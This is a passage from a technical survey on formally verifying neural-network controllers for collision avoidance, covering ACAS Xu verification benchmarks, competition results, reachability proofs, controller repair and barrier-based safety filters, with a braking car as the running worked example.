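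The split into four exact pieces does not carry over to such networks either. With one input, a unit switches at a single speed, so a box can end there. With five inputs, a unit switches along a surface that runs at an angle through the boxes. A verifier can follow these surfaces by splitting on units, but then it again has to go through the combinations of on and off units.

Katz and colleagues' robustness experiment is consistent with this account. They tested whether the advisory stays the same when each input can change by up to δ. For one of the five starting points, the proof took 6 seconds at δ = 0.01 and four hours at δ = 0.1. For another, the proof took ten minutes at δ = 0.025, and at δ = 0.05 Reluplex found an input with a different advisory.

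The difficulty of a proof depends on the network's structure as well as the function it computes. A competition benchmark called Relusplitter rewrites networks to have more undecided units while computing the same outputs, which makes the same property harder to prove. A timeout is therefore not evidence that the policy is unsafe.

### The ten ACAS Xu properties

The ten properties that Katz and colleagues wrote for the 45 small networks became the field's standard test. In these networks a low score is good. The competition checks the first four properties on all 45 networks and each of the other six on a single network, which makes 186 instances. The last column is based on the assumption that the published list of instances follows the order of the properties, as the pattern of results suggests.

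| | Requirement | Reluplex, 2017 | Competition, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship, the score of "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 41 proved, 4 timeouts | 45 proved |
| 2 | Under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 1 proved, 35 violated | 6 proved, 39 violated |
| 3 | If the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the advisory is not "clear of conflict" | 42 proved | 42 proved, 3 violated |
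| 4 | If the intruder is directly ahead and flying away more slowly than the ownship, the advisory is not "clear of conflict" | 42 proved | 42 proved, 3 violated |
| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | Proved | Proved |
| 6 | If the intruder is far enough away, the advisory is "clear of conflict" | Proved | Proved |
| 7 | If vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | Timeout | Violated |
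| 8 | If vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the advisory is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Violated | Violated |
| 9 | If the intruder is nearby, the advisory is "strong left" even after "weak right" | Proved | Proved |
| 10 | If the intruder is far away, another of the networks also advises "clear of conflict" | Proved | Proved |

A violated property may reveal a fault in the network or in the requirement. Katz and colleagues judged the violations of property 2 acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8 revealed a real fault in the network, whose output differed from the table it was meant to copy. Simulations had already suggested this problem, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

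Katz and colleagues proved properties 3 and 4 for 42 networks, so the three violations of each property must come from the networks they left out. Those appear to be the networks used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft have the longest times until they lose vertical separation, so an intruder straight ahead may not yet require a turn.

All ten properties describe situations in which a person can say in advance which advisory is right, or at least which would be wrong. They barely cover encounters near a switching boundary, where the choice between turning left and turning right is close.

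### How much faster verifiers have become

The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per ACAS Xu instance so that all 186 would fit into six hours. Thirteen tools took part.

| Tool | Proved | Violated | Total | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 186 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 139 | 47 | 186 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 139 | 47 | 186 | 0 |
| CORA | 137 | 47 | 184 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 44 | 183 | 0 |
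| nnenum | 139 | 44 | 183 | 1 |
| Bright | 133 | 46 | 179 | 0 |
| ACT | 132 | 46 | 178 | 3 |
| NNV | 130 | 47 | 177 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 115 | 42 | 157 | 0 |
| n2v | 80 | 38 | 118 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 54 | 38 | 92 | 0 |
| Agate | 85 | 0 | 85 | 46 |

The organisers penalised wrong answers and violations reported without a valid counterexample. Agate's team attributes its poor result partly to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. SobolBox samples the network and searches for extreme outputs, so its 115 "proofs" are not actual proofs, and its developer calls its positive verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". All 115 were correct here, but SobolBox received two penalties on a benchmark of image generators.

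In 2017, Reluplex took 110 hours to prove property 1 for 41 networks. In 2026, PyRAT proved it for all 45 in less than three seconds each. Property 6 took Reluplex 50 hours and PyRAT ten seconds. Reluplex timed out on property 7, but α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds. Better hardware accounts for some of the gain, since Reluplex did not use a graphics processor.

The tools still perform differently on some instances. For one network, α,β-CROWN took 13 seconds to check property 2 and nnenum took 67, while eight of the thirteen tools did not determine whether the property held.

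The competition has also grown. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) evaluated seven tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. The 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, is a new tool that developers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. It received no penalties in the regular track, but its rapid development makes it more important to know how to check a verifier's answers.

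### Rounding errors and checkable proofs

Mathematical proofs about networks usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. For speeds just below 20 m/s, f(v) exceeds v²/10 by less than the rounding step of single-precision arithmetic, which is about four millionths of a metre for values near 40 m. A computer therefore cannot reliably confirm the inequality, even though it is true. Rounding can also lead a verifier to "prove" a property that the network violates when it runs.

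Jia and Rinard showed in 2021 that rounding errors are a practical problem for verifiers. They exploited these errors to find altered inputs that fooled an image classifier, although a complete verifier had declared it robust to such changes. Reluplex has the same weakness. The method is sound and complete in exact arithmetic, but the program used double-precision numbers for speed. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues state that these checks raise confidence in the results but don't guarantee soundness. PyRAT's developers say their tool accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

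Rounding also affects counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the property only when a small tolerance was allowed, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Ladner and colleagues changed the rule in 2026. The input must now lie exactly within the region, and the organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output breaks the condition exactly, the counterexample is valid and the organisers can penalise tools that claimed a proof. If the output breaks it only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but its result does not count against other tools. The reference run also rounds, so results very close to a boundary still depend on numerical details.

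The competition usually has no independent record of the right answers, so nobody would notice if every tool wrongly reported a proof. Some benchmarks therefore have known answers or deliberately hidden counterexamples. Eight of the thirteen tools in the regular track received at least one penalty. α,β-CROWN received one on a benchmark of hidden counterexamples.

A better safeguard is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes such proofs as trees. Each branch point splits the problem into cases on one unit, and each end point needs a certificate that no counterexample exists in that case. The certificate is a list of multipliers for the linear constraints.

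For the car, suppose f(v) could be 20 m or less at a speed of 15 m/s or more. At those speeds, f(v) = 3.5v − 30. Multiplying v ≥ 15 by 3.5 and subtracting 30 gives f(v) ≥ 22.5, which contradicts f(v) ≤ 20. A checker needs only the multiplier 3.5 to confirm this, and it can use exact fractions. The check is valid even if the search that found the multiplier is unreliable.

Proof size is a difficulty because a proof can contain a very large number of intermediate results. Isac and colleagues remove the ones that the conclusion does not depend on. Their best method reduced proof size by 37% to 82% on average, depending on the benchmark, and checking time by 30% to 88%, but it added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition, but in 2026 tools could still report a property as proved without supplying a proof.

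### Bounding the probability of a wrong output

Ordinary verification returns "violated" whether a network fails at one input in a billion or at a third of them. The lowered version of f from the section on learning theory leaves too little room to brake at 29% of speeds, but a single counterexample would not show how common this failure is. Probabilistic verification computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that the output is safe, given a distribution of inputs.

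Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, assume that the inputs follow a normal distribution, as they might with sensor noise. Their method sorts boxes of inputs into safe, unsafe and undecided. It repeatedly takes the undecided box with the highest probability and samples points in it, favouring those near the safety boundary. It then fits a decision tree to the samples to divide the box roughly along that boundary, and checks each part with linear bounds. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower limit on the probability of a safe output, and one minus the total for the unsafe boxes is an upper limit.

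On nine ACAS Xu networks, the method took between 47 seconds and six and a half minutes per network on a graphics processor. It bounded the probability of a safe output between 98.5% and 100% for the network with the narrowest range, and between 92.4% and 100% for the one with the widest. A simpler method that always halves the longest side of a box reached the two-hour time limit on all nine. For a simulated rocket lander with nine inputs, the gap between the bounds ranged from 8 to 65 percentage points. Li and colleagues observe that a box that barely touches the boundary can need many further splits, which also slows ordinary proofs.

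These limits are still too wide for rare events. The final ACAS Xu networks had 145 near mid-air collisions per million simulated encounters, or 0.0145%. A near mid-air collision differs from a wrong advisory, but a method that leaves 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points undecided could not resolve a rate that small. The result also depends on the assumed distribution of inputs, which someone has to justify with data.

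It is also unclear which version of property 2 the ACAS Xu percentages describe. Li and colleagues say the property forbids "clear of conflict" as the best advisory, while Katz and colleagues forbid it only as the worst. The experiment is still useful for comparing methods.

### What an open-loop proof leaves out

The ten properties concern the scores that one network computes from one exact state. In flight, ACAS Xu combines and adjusts many such scores before it issues an advisory. A proof that the network gives "strong right" the best score therefore does not show that the system will issue "strong right". To show that, engineers would have to prove the property for the whole calculation.

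The ten properties also don't cover how the aircraft move or whether they collide. Katz and colleagues acknowledged this gap in 2017 and suggested combining their method with earlier work on the ACAS X table that identified states from which no collision can occur.

If the car's controller decides only once per second, the car can travel another v metres before it brakes, so the requirement changes from f(v) ≥ v²/10 to f(v) ≥ v + v²/10. At 20 m/s the new requirement is 60 m, but f(20) is 40 m. The four-piece proof of the old requirement is still correct, but the network fails the new one at every speed above zero.

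## Proofs about the vehicle and its controller together

The car can crash even when interval arithmetic has proved its braking rule correct. Suppose it brakes whenever d ≤ f(v) + 0.5 but checks this condition only once per second. If it checks when it is 41 m from the obstacle and moving at 20 m/s, it coasts for another second, starts braking at 21 m, and hits the obstacle at 13.8 m/s.

The controller has to allow for the distance the car covers between decisions. If decisions are T seconds apart, it should brake whenever d ≤ f(v) + 0.5 + vT, which is 60.5 m at 20 m/s with T = 1. Take T = 1 and suppose d ≥ v²/10 at one decision. If the controller brakes, the remaining distance and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so the inequality still holds at the next decision. If it coasts, d must be more than f(v) + 0.5 + v. The car then travels v metres, leaving more than f(v) + 0.5,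 which is at least v²/10. So if the inequality holds at the first decision, it holds at every later one and at every moment in between.

A set of states is invariant if the system never leaves it once inside. The proof rules out a collision but does not describe how the car behaves inside the set. For example, from 60 m away at 20 m/s, the repaired controller brakes for one second, which leaves the car 42.5 m away at 15 m/s. The threshold at that speed is 38 m, so the controller coasts for a second, then brakes until the car stops 5 m short. A passenger would notice the interruption in braking.

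### Following every encounter forwards

The proof for the car is short because the car's motion is simple and f has four straight pieces. For aircraft, researchers usually have a computer construct the invariant set. Forward reachability starts from a set of initial states, computes every state the system could be in one step later, and repeats. The computer stores these states as small boxes in state space, called cells.

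Under the repaired braking rule, consider the cell with distances from 58 to 60 m and speeds from 19 to 20 m/s. The controller coasts at 19 m/s, where the braking threshold is 56 m, and brakes at 20 m/s. Because both commands occur in the cell, the method allows either one from any state in it, including coasting from 58 m at 20 m/s. That would leave the car 38 m from the obstacle and unable to stop, but the real controller never coasts from that state.

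This over-approximation keeps the method sound because it omits no real trajectory, so the system is safe if the computed states include no collision. A computed collision may be a false alarm, however, because some of the computed states may be ones the system can't reach. Smaller cells cause fewer false alarms but take more computation.

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) applied the method to two open-source imitations of ACAS X. VerticalCAS gives climb and descend advisories, and HorizontalCAS gives the same five turn advisories as ACAS Xu. The researchers used the network verifier ReluVal to find which advisories each network can give anywhere in each cell. They then moved every reachable cell forward one second under each of its possible advisories and marked all the cells that the result touched. The computation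 stops when it reaches a near mid-air collision or when the set of reachable cells no longer changes. The second outcome proves safety for all later time, because the set is invariant.

The VerticalCAS proof assumes an intruder in level flight and uses 653,600 cells, for which ReluVal needed 5.5 CPU-hours. It shows that the aircraft are at least 390 ft apart vertically when they lose horizontal separation, provided the pilot accelerates at exactly the expected rate after an alert. A vertical separation of less than 100 ft would count as a near mid-air collision. With a tolerance of 5 ft/s² either way, the guaranteed separation falls to 101 ft, and at 6 ft/s² the proof fails.

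A pilot who responds up to three seconds late causes a different problem. Suppose the intruder is just above and the network advises a descent, but the pilot is still following an earlier advisory to climb. The ownship passes above the intruder, and the network may then reverse its advisory to a climb. In the analysis, repeated reversals like this could end in a near mid-air collision. Adding a rule that blocks a second reversal restored the proof.

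HorizontalCAS was much harder to verify, even with the ownship's speed fixed at 200 ft/s and the intruder's at 185 ft/s. The analysis used 74.1 million cells and 14.8 billion ReluVal queries, which took 227 CPU-hours. It proved a separation of at least 1,046 ft if the intruder flies exactly straight and the ownship turns at exactly the advised rate. Allowing the turn rate to deviate slightly made a near mid-air collision reachable. Julian and Kochenderfer then lowered the penalty for alerts, recomputed the table and retrained the networks. The new networks were provably safe with a tolerance of 0.2 degrees per second, but they alert more often.

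The HorizontalCAS proof also failed when both aircraft had the same speed, because small over-approximation errors let the intruder move closer with every step. Some such failures are real, since an intruder as fast and agile as the ownship can chase it into a collision. Allowing for errors of up to 5% in the measured position made the ReluVal queries take about a hundred times longer. The proof then failed because many cells contained both "strong left" and "strong right" advisories, so the networks might have kept switching between them until the aircraft collided.

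A network can also fail an open-loop check and still be safe in closed loop. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues (2020) trained 50 networks on an early table for ACAS sXu, the version for small drones. They tested 45 for local robustness, which here means that when neighbouring grid points in the table share an advisory, the network gives that advisory everywhere between them. On average the networks did so in 97.7% of the sampled volume, but the worst did so in only 67%.

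The closed-loop analysis used one pair of speeds and an intruder flying straight. With 6.9 million cells it was inconclusive, but with 34.6 million it proved that, with the networks, the aircraft are at least 1,000 ft apart when they lose vertical separation. For the original table, the same analysis guaranteed only 781 ft. When both turn rates could vary by 0.1 degrees per second, the guarantee was 819 ft for the networks and 410 ft for the table, below the 500 ft limit. At 0.2 degrees per second, the analysis could not prove either safe. These figures are lower limits because the analysis over-approximates, so the table may keep aircraft further apart than the analysis could prove.

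A different approach follows a small set of starting states through the ACAS Xu networks themselves. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, by Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, defines ten closed-loop properties as a counterpart to the ten open-loop ones. Each is an encounter on a collision course, such as a head-on approach or a fast intruder catching up from behind. The aircraft are at the same altitude, so the encounters use only five of the 45 networks, and the controller decides every two seconds. The ownship may start anywhere in a region 10,000 ft wide and 400 ft long.

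The researchers represented the reachable states as star sets, which are flat-sided shapes that can follow the true set more closely than boxes. When a set contains two possible advisories, the method splits it in two and tracks which advisory belongs to each part. Splitting at each of ten decisions produces 512 sets, whereas combining every set with every advisory would produce 781,250 sets. Two tools proved all ten properties; nnenum averaged 172 seconds per property and NNV 39 hours. According to Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, an earlier study with interval methods had verified only 75% of the starting area for intruders approaching from the side.

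In two of the ten encounters, the tools' models of the same system gave different results. In ordinary simulations of the tail chase, the ownship's sideways position differed by 243 ft on average between the models. Possible causes include different solvers and slightly different models of the aircraft. In this encounter the ownship turns left or right depending on which side of the intruder's path it starts, so a tiny numerical difference near the middle can send it the other way. Both versions were safe, but the difference shows that a closed-loop proof can't be more reliable than the program that models the motion.

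### Working backwards from the collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran tried to prove all 45 networks safe at every speed and angle in their operating range. They assumed perfect sensors, an ownship that follows each advisory exactly and at once, an intruder that flies straight, and a constant speed for each aircraft. These conditions are easier than those a real system would face, so a collision could not be blamed on noise or a slow pilot.

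They rounded the state before passing it to the network, which turns the controller into something like a large lookup table. They also worked backwards in time:

1. Cover all near mid-air collisions with small sets of states. With positions in steps of 500 ft, speeds in steps of 100 ft/s and headings in steps of 1.5 degrees, this takes 1,267,200 sets.
2. For each set, compute the states from which the aircraft would have arrived there after one second under the advisory then in force.
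3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier states, and discard the ones in which the networks would have given a different advisory.
4. Repeat until no states are left or the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, where the networks are not yet active.

If no set has any states left, the rounded system is safe. If the search reaches 60,760 ft, it has found a complete encounter that ends in a near mid-air collision. The search is exact for the rounded system because an aircraft turning at a fixed rate for one second moves according to a linear formula. The search only runs the networks, so it needs no network verifier.

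Rounding can create collisions that the original networks would avoid. Bak and Tran therefore replayed each encounter without rounding and, if no near mid-air collision occurred, made the rounding finer and searched again. On the full operating range, the search usually found a real near mid-air collision in less than a minute. They describe four:

| Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | What happened |
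|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The networks ordered a turn once the intruder was in range, but the ownship was too slow to get clear |
| 114 | 1,100 | The networks turned the ownship into the path of an intruder catching up from behind |
| 964 | 1,198 | The networks kept ordering a right turn in the final seconds, and the aircraft passed 498 ft apart |
| 111 | 390 | The advisory changed from "weak left" to "strong right" as the intruder passed behind |

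A longer range might prevent the first collision. The second is more worrying because the published starting positions and speeds imply that the aircraft would have passed about 4,300 ft apart if neither had turned. Following the networks' advisories brought them within 254 ft. A system that causes such collisions can still have a risk ratio below 1 if it prevents more collisions than it causes.

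The fourth collision probably comes from the way the networks receive angles. The direction of the intruder, θ, runs from −180° to 180°, and both ends mean "directly behind". When an intruder crosses behind the ownship, θ jumps from one end to the other although the aircraft have hardly moved. Nothing in the network's structure ensures similar scores at both ends. In this encounter the advisory switched at that jump, 142 seconds into a 159-second trace. HorizontalCAS avoids the jump in θ because its networks take the intruder's position as x and y coordinates, but they still take the relative heading as an angle, which can jump in the same way.

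Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next restricted the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. With positions rounded to 250 ft and speeds to 50 ft/s, they proved all 3.7 million cases safe in 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. The proof doesn't extend much below 1,000 ft/s, since a search between 950 and 1,000 ft/s found the collision at 964 ft/s. Airliners and nearly all drones cruise more slowly than 950 ft/s.

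The proof covers the rounded system, so a manufacturer could rely on it only by building the same rounding into the aircraft. It also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying towards each other, each at 1,200 ft/s, close 2,400 ft in that time, enough to cross the 1,000 ft danger zone between two checks. Bak and Tran note that using somewhat larger sets of states could extend the method to continuous time.

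They also ran the method at the fixed speeds of the HorizontalCAS proof. It took 60.6 seconds on 128 virtual processors, which is at most 2.2 CPU-hours. The HorizontalCAS proof took 227 CPU-hours, about a hundred times more, even though its networks were smaller. However, that proof holds for the networks without rounding. Most of that time also went into a map of possible advisories, which researchers can reuse when they change the assumptions about how the aircraft turn.

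Random simulation found some of the collisions but missed the extreme ones. In 150 million random encounters at the same altitude, there were about 17 near mid-air collisions per 1.5 million runs. In these collisions, the ownship averaged 133 ft/s and the intruder 998 ft/s, although one sentence in the paper swaps the two figures. None involved an intruder slower than 928 ft/s or an ownship faster than 452 ft/s. The backward search, however, found same-altitude collisions with an intruder at 390 ft/s and an ownship at 882 ft/s. Another 150 million runs, in which the aircraft started at different altitudes and a collision also required the right timing, produced about seven near mid-air collisions in total.

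*Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) reported that a proof for the unrounded networks over the full operating range was still out of reach, and proposed eight test problems of increasing difficulty instead. In the hardest, where speeds, headings and positions all vary, random simulation gave 8 near mid-air collisions per million encounters with an intruder that flies straight, and between 411 and 599 per million with one that turns steadily. All the horizontal proofs described so far assume an intruder that flies straight or turns by at most a few tenths of a degree per second.

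### Safe regions from the equations of motion

Researchers can sometimes derive the invariant set from the equations of motion, as with the car, and then check only that the network's advisories keep the aircraft inside it. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues derived such sets for the vertical advisories of ACAS X in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories in the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2017).

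Suppose an aircraft in level flight receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft per minute, or 25 ft/s, and the pilot accelerates at a quarter of gravity. The aircraft reaches 25 ft/s after 3.1 seconds, having climbed 39 ft, and then climbs steadily. It is 100 ft higher 5.6 seconds after the acceleration begins. An intruder in level flight at the original altitude is therefore in the safe region for this advisory if the two aircraft will stay horizontally separated for at least 5.6 seconds.

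This test is stricter than necessary because the system can change its advisory a second later. Jeannin and colleagues therefore defined "safeable" advisories as well. An advisory is safeable if, wherever the ownship ends up after following it until the next decision, a stronger advisory or a reversal can still prevent a collision. A system that starts with a safeable advisory available, and always selects one when it can, will avoid the intruder. This reduces the closed-loop question to an open-loop one that a network verifier can answer.

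*Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* describes this check for nine networks that give vertical advisories. The verifier, Reluplex, accepts only straight boundaries, so the researchers replaced the regions' curved edges with line segments that err on the strict side. They then searched for states in which a network gives an unsafeable advisory although a safeable one exists. Of the 42,032 queries, 3,957 (9.4%) found such a state, and in about two thirds of these the advisory was "clear of conflict".

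Some of the counterexamples were real faults, such as advising "clear of conflict" when a collision was imminent. Many others occurred where the climb and descend regions meet. Just before a collision becomes unavoidable, the states in which a climb is safeable and those in which a descent is safeable touch at a single point. The network would have to switch advisories exactly there, and a trained network will always miss the point slightly. The researchers proposed checking only states in which at least two advisories are safeable, which would leave the network a strip of states in which to switch.

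Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer used a more general version of this approach in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024). Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for hybrid systems, in which a vehicle moves continuously but its controller makes decisions at separate moments. An engineer uses it to prove that any controller that obeys a given condition stays safe indefinitely. For the car, the condition would be "coast only if d ≥ v + v²/10". A network verifier then only has to show that the network obeys the condition. Such conditions often contain squares and products, which most verifiers cannot handle, so Teuber and colleagues built NCubeV to check them. The approach avoids large grids of reachable states, but someone first has to find a condition and prove that it is sufficient.

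The derived regions also show which decisions affect safety. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s and decides once per second, it can safely coast for another second at 60 m or more, and it cannot avoid a crash below 40 m. The decision determines whether a crash becomes unavoidable only between 40 and 60 m. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues call such states critical and propose proving a network safe by checking only these.

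The researchers tested the idea on a simplified game in which two aircraft approach each other at constant horizontal speed. The intruder climbs or descends to intercept the ownship, which can accelerate slightly harder. They divided the states into 23.2 million cubes, of which about 185,000 (0.8%) were critical. They proved that a small network trained by reinforcement learning makes the right decision in only 21,400 of the critical cubes. More than 90% of the remaining critical cubes contained a counterexample.

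Only 9.9% of randomly simulated encounters visited a critical cube, so most encounters never test the decisions on which safety depends. A counterexample does not mean that the aircraft will collide, because it assumes that the intruder exploits the network's mistake as well as possible. Even so, the network is far from provably safe in the region where proof matters most.

### Repairing a controller that fails

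A failed proof does not show which decision to change. When the original car controller is 21 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, it already brakes, and no other command would prevent a collision. The mistake occurred one second earlier, at 41 m, when the controller coasted although braking would have stopped the car 1 m short of the obstacle. Retraining the network with more examples of this kind might correct that decision but could introduce errors elsewhere.

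*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a repair method that searches for the earlier decision that led to a possible collision. It applies to controllers that divide the state space into a finite grid of cells and give one command per cell. The method first runs forward reachability, including the states the vehicle passes through between decisions. When it finds a possible collision, it tries other commands at that point. If none helps, it goes back one decision and looks for a command that keeps the vehicle safe for one step longer, and so on. Two repairs may require different commands in the same cell, so a constraint solver looks for one command per cell that satisfies all the requirements while staying close to the original controller. The method then runs reachability again on the repaired controller.

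In one test, a car had to avoid hitting a slower car ahead that drove at constant speed. The starting states covered about 96% of the states, up to a set distance, from which braking could still prevent a collision. Kresse and colleagues repaired all five of their trained controllers and proved them safe for unlimited time. This took about 2 seconds per controller when the safety boundary was known in advance, and 19 seconds when the method was given only the definition of a collision and tried full braking as the repair.

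With the safety boundary known, the repairs changed the command in about 8% of the cells, mostly along that boundary. The competing approach, which repeatedly retrains and verifies the same kind of controller, changed the command in 97%. A similar loop for ordinary ReLU networks, with NCubeV as the verifier, took 29 minutes on average. Another method, which continued training towards the safety requirement without knowing the boundary, produced no controller that avoided every collision, even in random tests.

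In a second test, a car had to steer past two obstacles. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 random runs, but reachability analysis found a possible collision after three steps. The repair changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the new controller passed the analysis. The simulated car almost never visited some of the changed cells, so the predicted collision may have been rare or a false alarm caused by over-approximation. The proof for the repaired controller is valid in either case.

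All of these systems have few state variables, and the controllers are of a special type that rounds its inputs and runs as a logic circuit. Kresse and colleagues did not test the method on aircraft encounters. The method also needs more computation as the number of steps between the mistake and the collision grows. In an encounter like those that Bak and Tran found, a bad turn can come nearly a minute before the near mid-air collision, so the method would have to search back through dozens of decisions.

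### Certificates that trajectories converge

The grids in reachability methods, like score tables, grow rapidly with every added state variable. Certificates avoid the grid. A certificate is a function whose properties imply something about all trajectories in a region if they hold at every state there. Learned barrier functions are certificates that mark out a safe set directly. Other certificates prove contraction, meaning that any two trajectories of the controlled vehicle move closer together over time.

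Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, trained a controller and its contraction certificate together for a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables. The certificate is a second network that defines how to measure the distance between two states. Training computes linear bounds on the contraction condition over whole regions, and the loss is zero only if the condition holds throughout them.

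This requires finding the worst case over all 10 × 10 matrices whose entries lie between given limits. Checking every combination of limits would take 2¹⁰⁰ (more than 10³⁰) cases. Harapanahalli and colleagues used an older theorem that reduces this to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases, which a graphics processor can check in parallel. Training took less than 11 minutes, and the certified region includes tilts of up to 22.5 degrees.

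The certificate guarantees that the quadrotor converges on a planned path, provided that a sufficiently wide tube around the path stays inside the region. It does not guarantee that the path avoids obstacles. The guaranteed rate of convergence is 10% per second in the distance defined by the learned certificate. In ordinary units, the limits on the certificate allow the error to grow to about seven times (√50) its initial size, and the bound takes almost 20 seconds to fall back to the initial error. A planner that relied on this guarantee alone would have to keep its paths well away from every obstacle.

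Harapanahalli and colleagues did not prove that the certified region is invariant, and they placed no limit on the commands the controller can send to the motors. In their simulations, some trajectories left the region and returned to the planned path, which the theorem does not guarantee.

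## Learned safety boundaries and run-time safety filters

The proofs so far covered the policy itself. Another strategy leaves the policy unproved and puts a small component, called a safety filter, between it and the vehicle. The filter passes on commands that keep the vehicle in the safe set and changes the others. If the filter works, the policy can be a network of any size, trained in any way, because the proof only has to cover the filter.

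*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety filter into three parts: a monitor that checks whether the policy's command is safe, a fallback policy that can always keep the vehicle safe, and a rule for replacing commands that fail the check. Designers usually build all three from one function of the state, either a Hamilton-Jacobi safety value or a barrier function.

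### The Hamilton-Jacobi safety value

A score table averages over possible outcomes, so it has no sharp safety boundary. The Hamilton-Jacobi safety value is the vehicle's smallest distance to collision if it manoeuvres as well as possible against worst-case disturbances and traffic. The states where this value is zero or more form the largest possible safe set.

The car's best manoeuvre is full braking, which stops it d − v²/10 metres short of the obstacle. At 20 m/s and 44 m away, the value is 4 m. At the same speed and 35 m away, it is −5 m, because the car needs 5 m more road to stop than it has.

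A differential equation determines the value V, the closest approach within the next τ seconds. For a car at distance d and speed v, V = d − vτ + 2.5τ² under full braking until the car stops. At v = 20 m/s and τ = 1 s, V falls by 20 − 5 = 15 m per second of additional lookahead. In the equation, this rate must equal the rate at which V changes as the car moves under its best command with τ held fixed. Here d falls at 20 m/s, which lowers V at 20 m/s, and v falls at 5 m/s², which raises V at 5 m/s. The net rate is again a fall of 15 m/s, so the two rates agree.

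The standard method solves the equation on a grid, which, like a score table, grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) used 81 points per variable for a two-aircraft encounter with three state variables, or about 530,000 points in total. A quadrotor with 13 state variables would need more than 10²⁴ points at the same resolution.

### The barrier condition and the nearest allowed command

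The simplest filter does nothing until the safety value reaches zero and then applies the fallback. For the car, it would allow coasting until d = v²/10 and then brake fully. Wang and colleagues note that this filter interferes as little as possible in principle, but can make the commands switch back and forth when the policy keeps steering towards the boundary.

A barrier function h gives a smoother filter. It is non-negative only on safe states, and some permitted command can always satisfy

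ḣ ≥ −αh

where ḣ is the rate of change of h and α is a positive constant. The margin h may therefore shrink by at most a fraction α of itself per second, and at h = 0 it may not shrink at all. The filter picks the command nearest to the policy's that meets this condition. When a command has several components, such as thrust and turn rate, a small optimisation problem finds the nearest one at every step.

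For the car, let h = d − v²/10 and let a be the acceleration. The distance changes at −v and the speed at a, so ḣ = −v − va/5. At 20 m/s this is −20 − 4a. At 44 m the margin h is 4 m, so with α = 1 the condition is −20 − 4a ≥ −4, which gives a ≤ −4 m/s². The filter therefore changes a commanded −2 m/s² to −4 m/s² but leaves a commanded −4.5 m/s² unchanged. At 40 m the margin is zero, and the filter allows only full braking, a = −5 m/s².

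| Distance at 20 m/s | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed, α = 1 | Highest acceleration allowed, α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |
| 42 m | 2 m | −4.5 m/s² | −2.5 m/s² |
| 44 m | 4 m | −4 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 m/s² | 20 m/s² |

A small α makes the filter brake early and gently, while a large α makes it brake late and hard. The choice of α does not affect safety if the filter acts continuously, but real filters act at intervals. With α = 5, the filter lets a car coast 44 m from the obstacle. If the next decision comes one second later, the car is 24 m away and hits the obstacle at 12.6 m/s even with full braking. With α = 1 and one decision per second, the margin stays non-negative as long as the car only coasts or brakes.

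### Why barriers are hard to write by hand

Distance to the obstacle is not a valid barrier, even for the car. With h = d, the rate ḣ is −v regardless of braking, so at the boundary no command can stop h from falling. A barrier must account for everything that limits the vehicle's ability to avoid the obstacle. For a quadrotor, which has to tilt before it can slow its sideways motion, that includes its attitude and rotation rates. According to *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (Bhave and Khound, 2026), the usual method for such vehicles combines the distance with its rate of change, but the designer has to choose the constants, and there is no guarantee that the vehicle's limits allow the commands the barrier requires.

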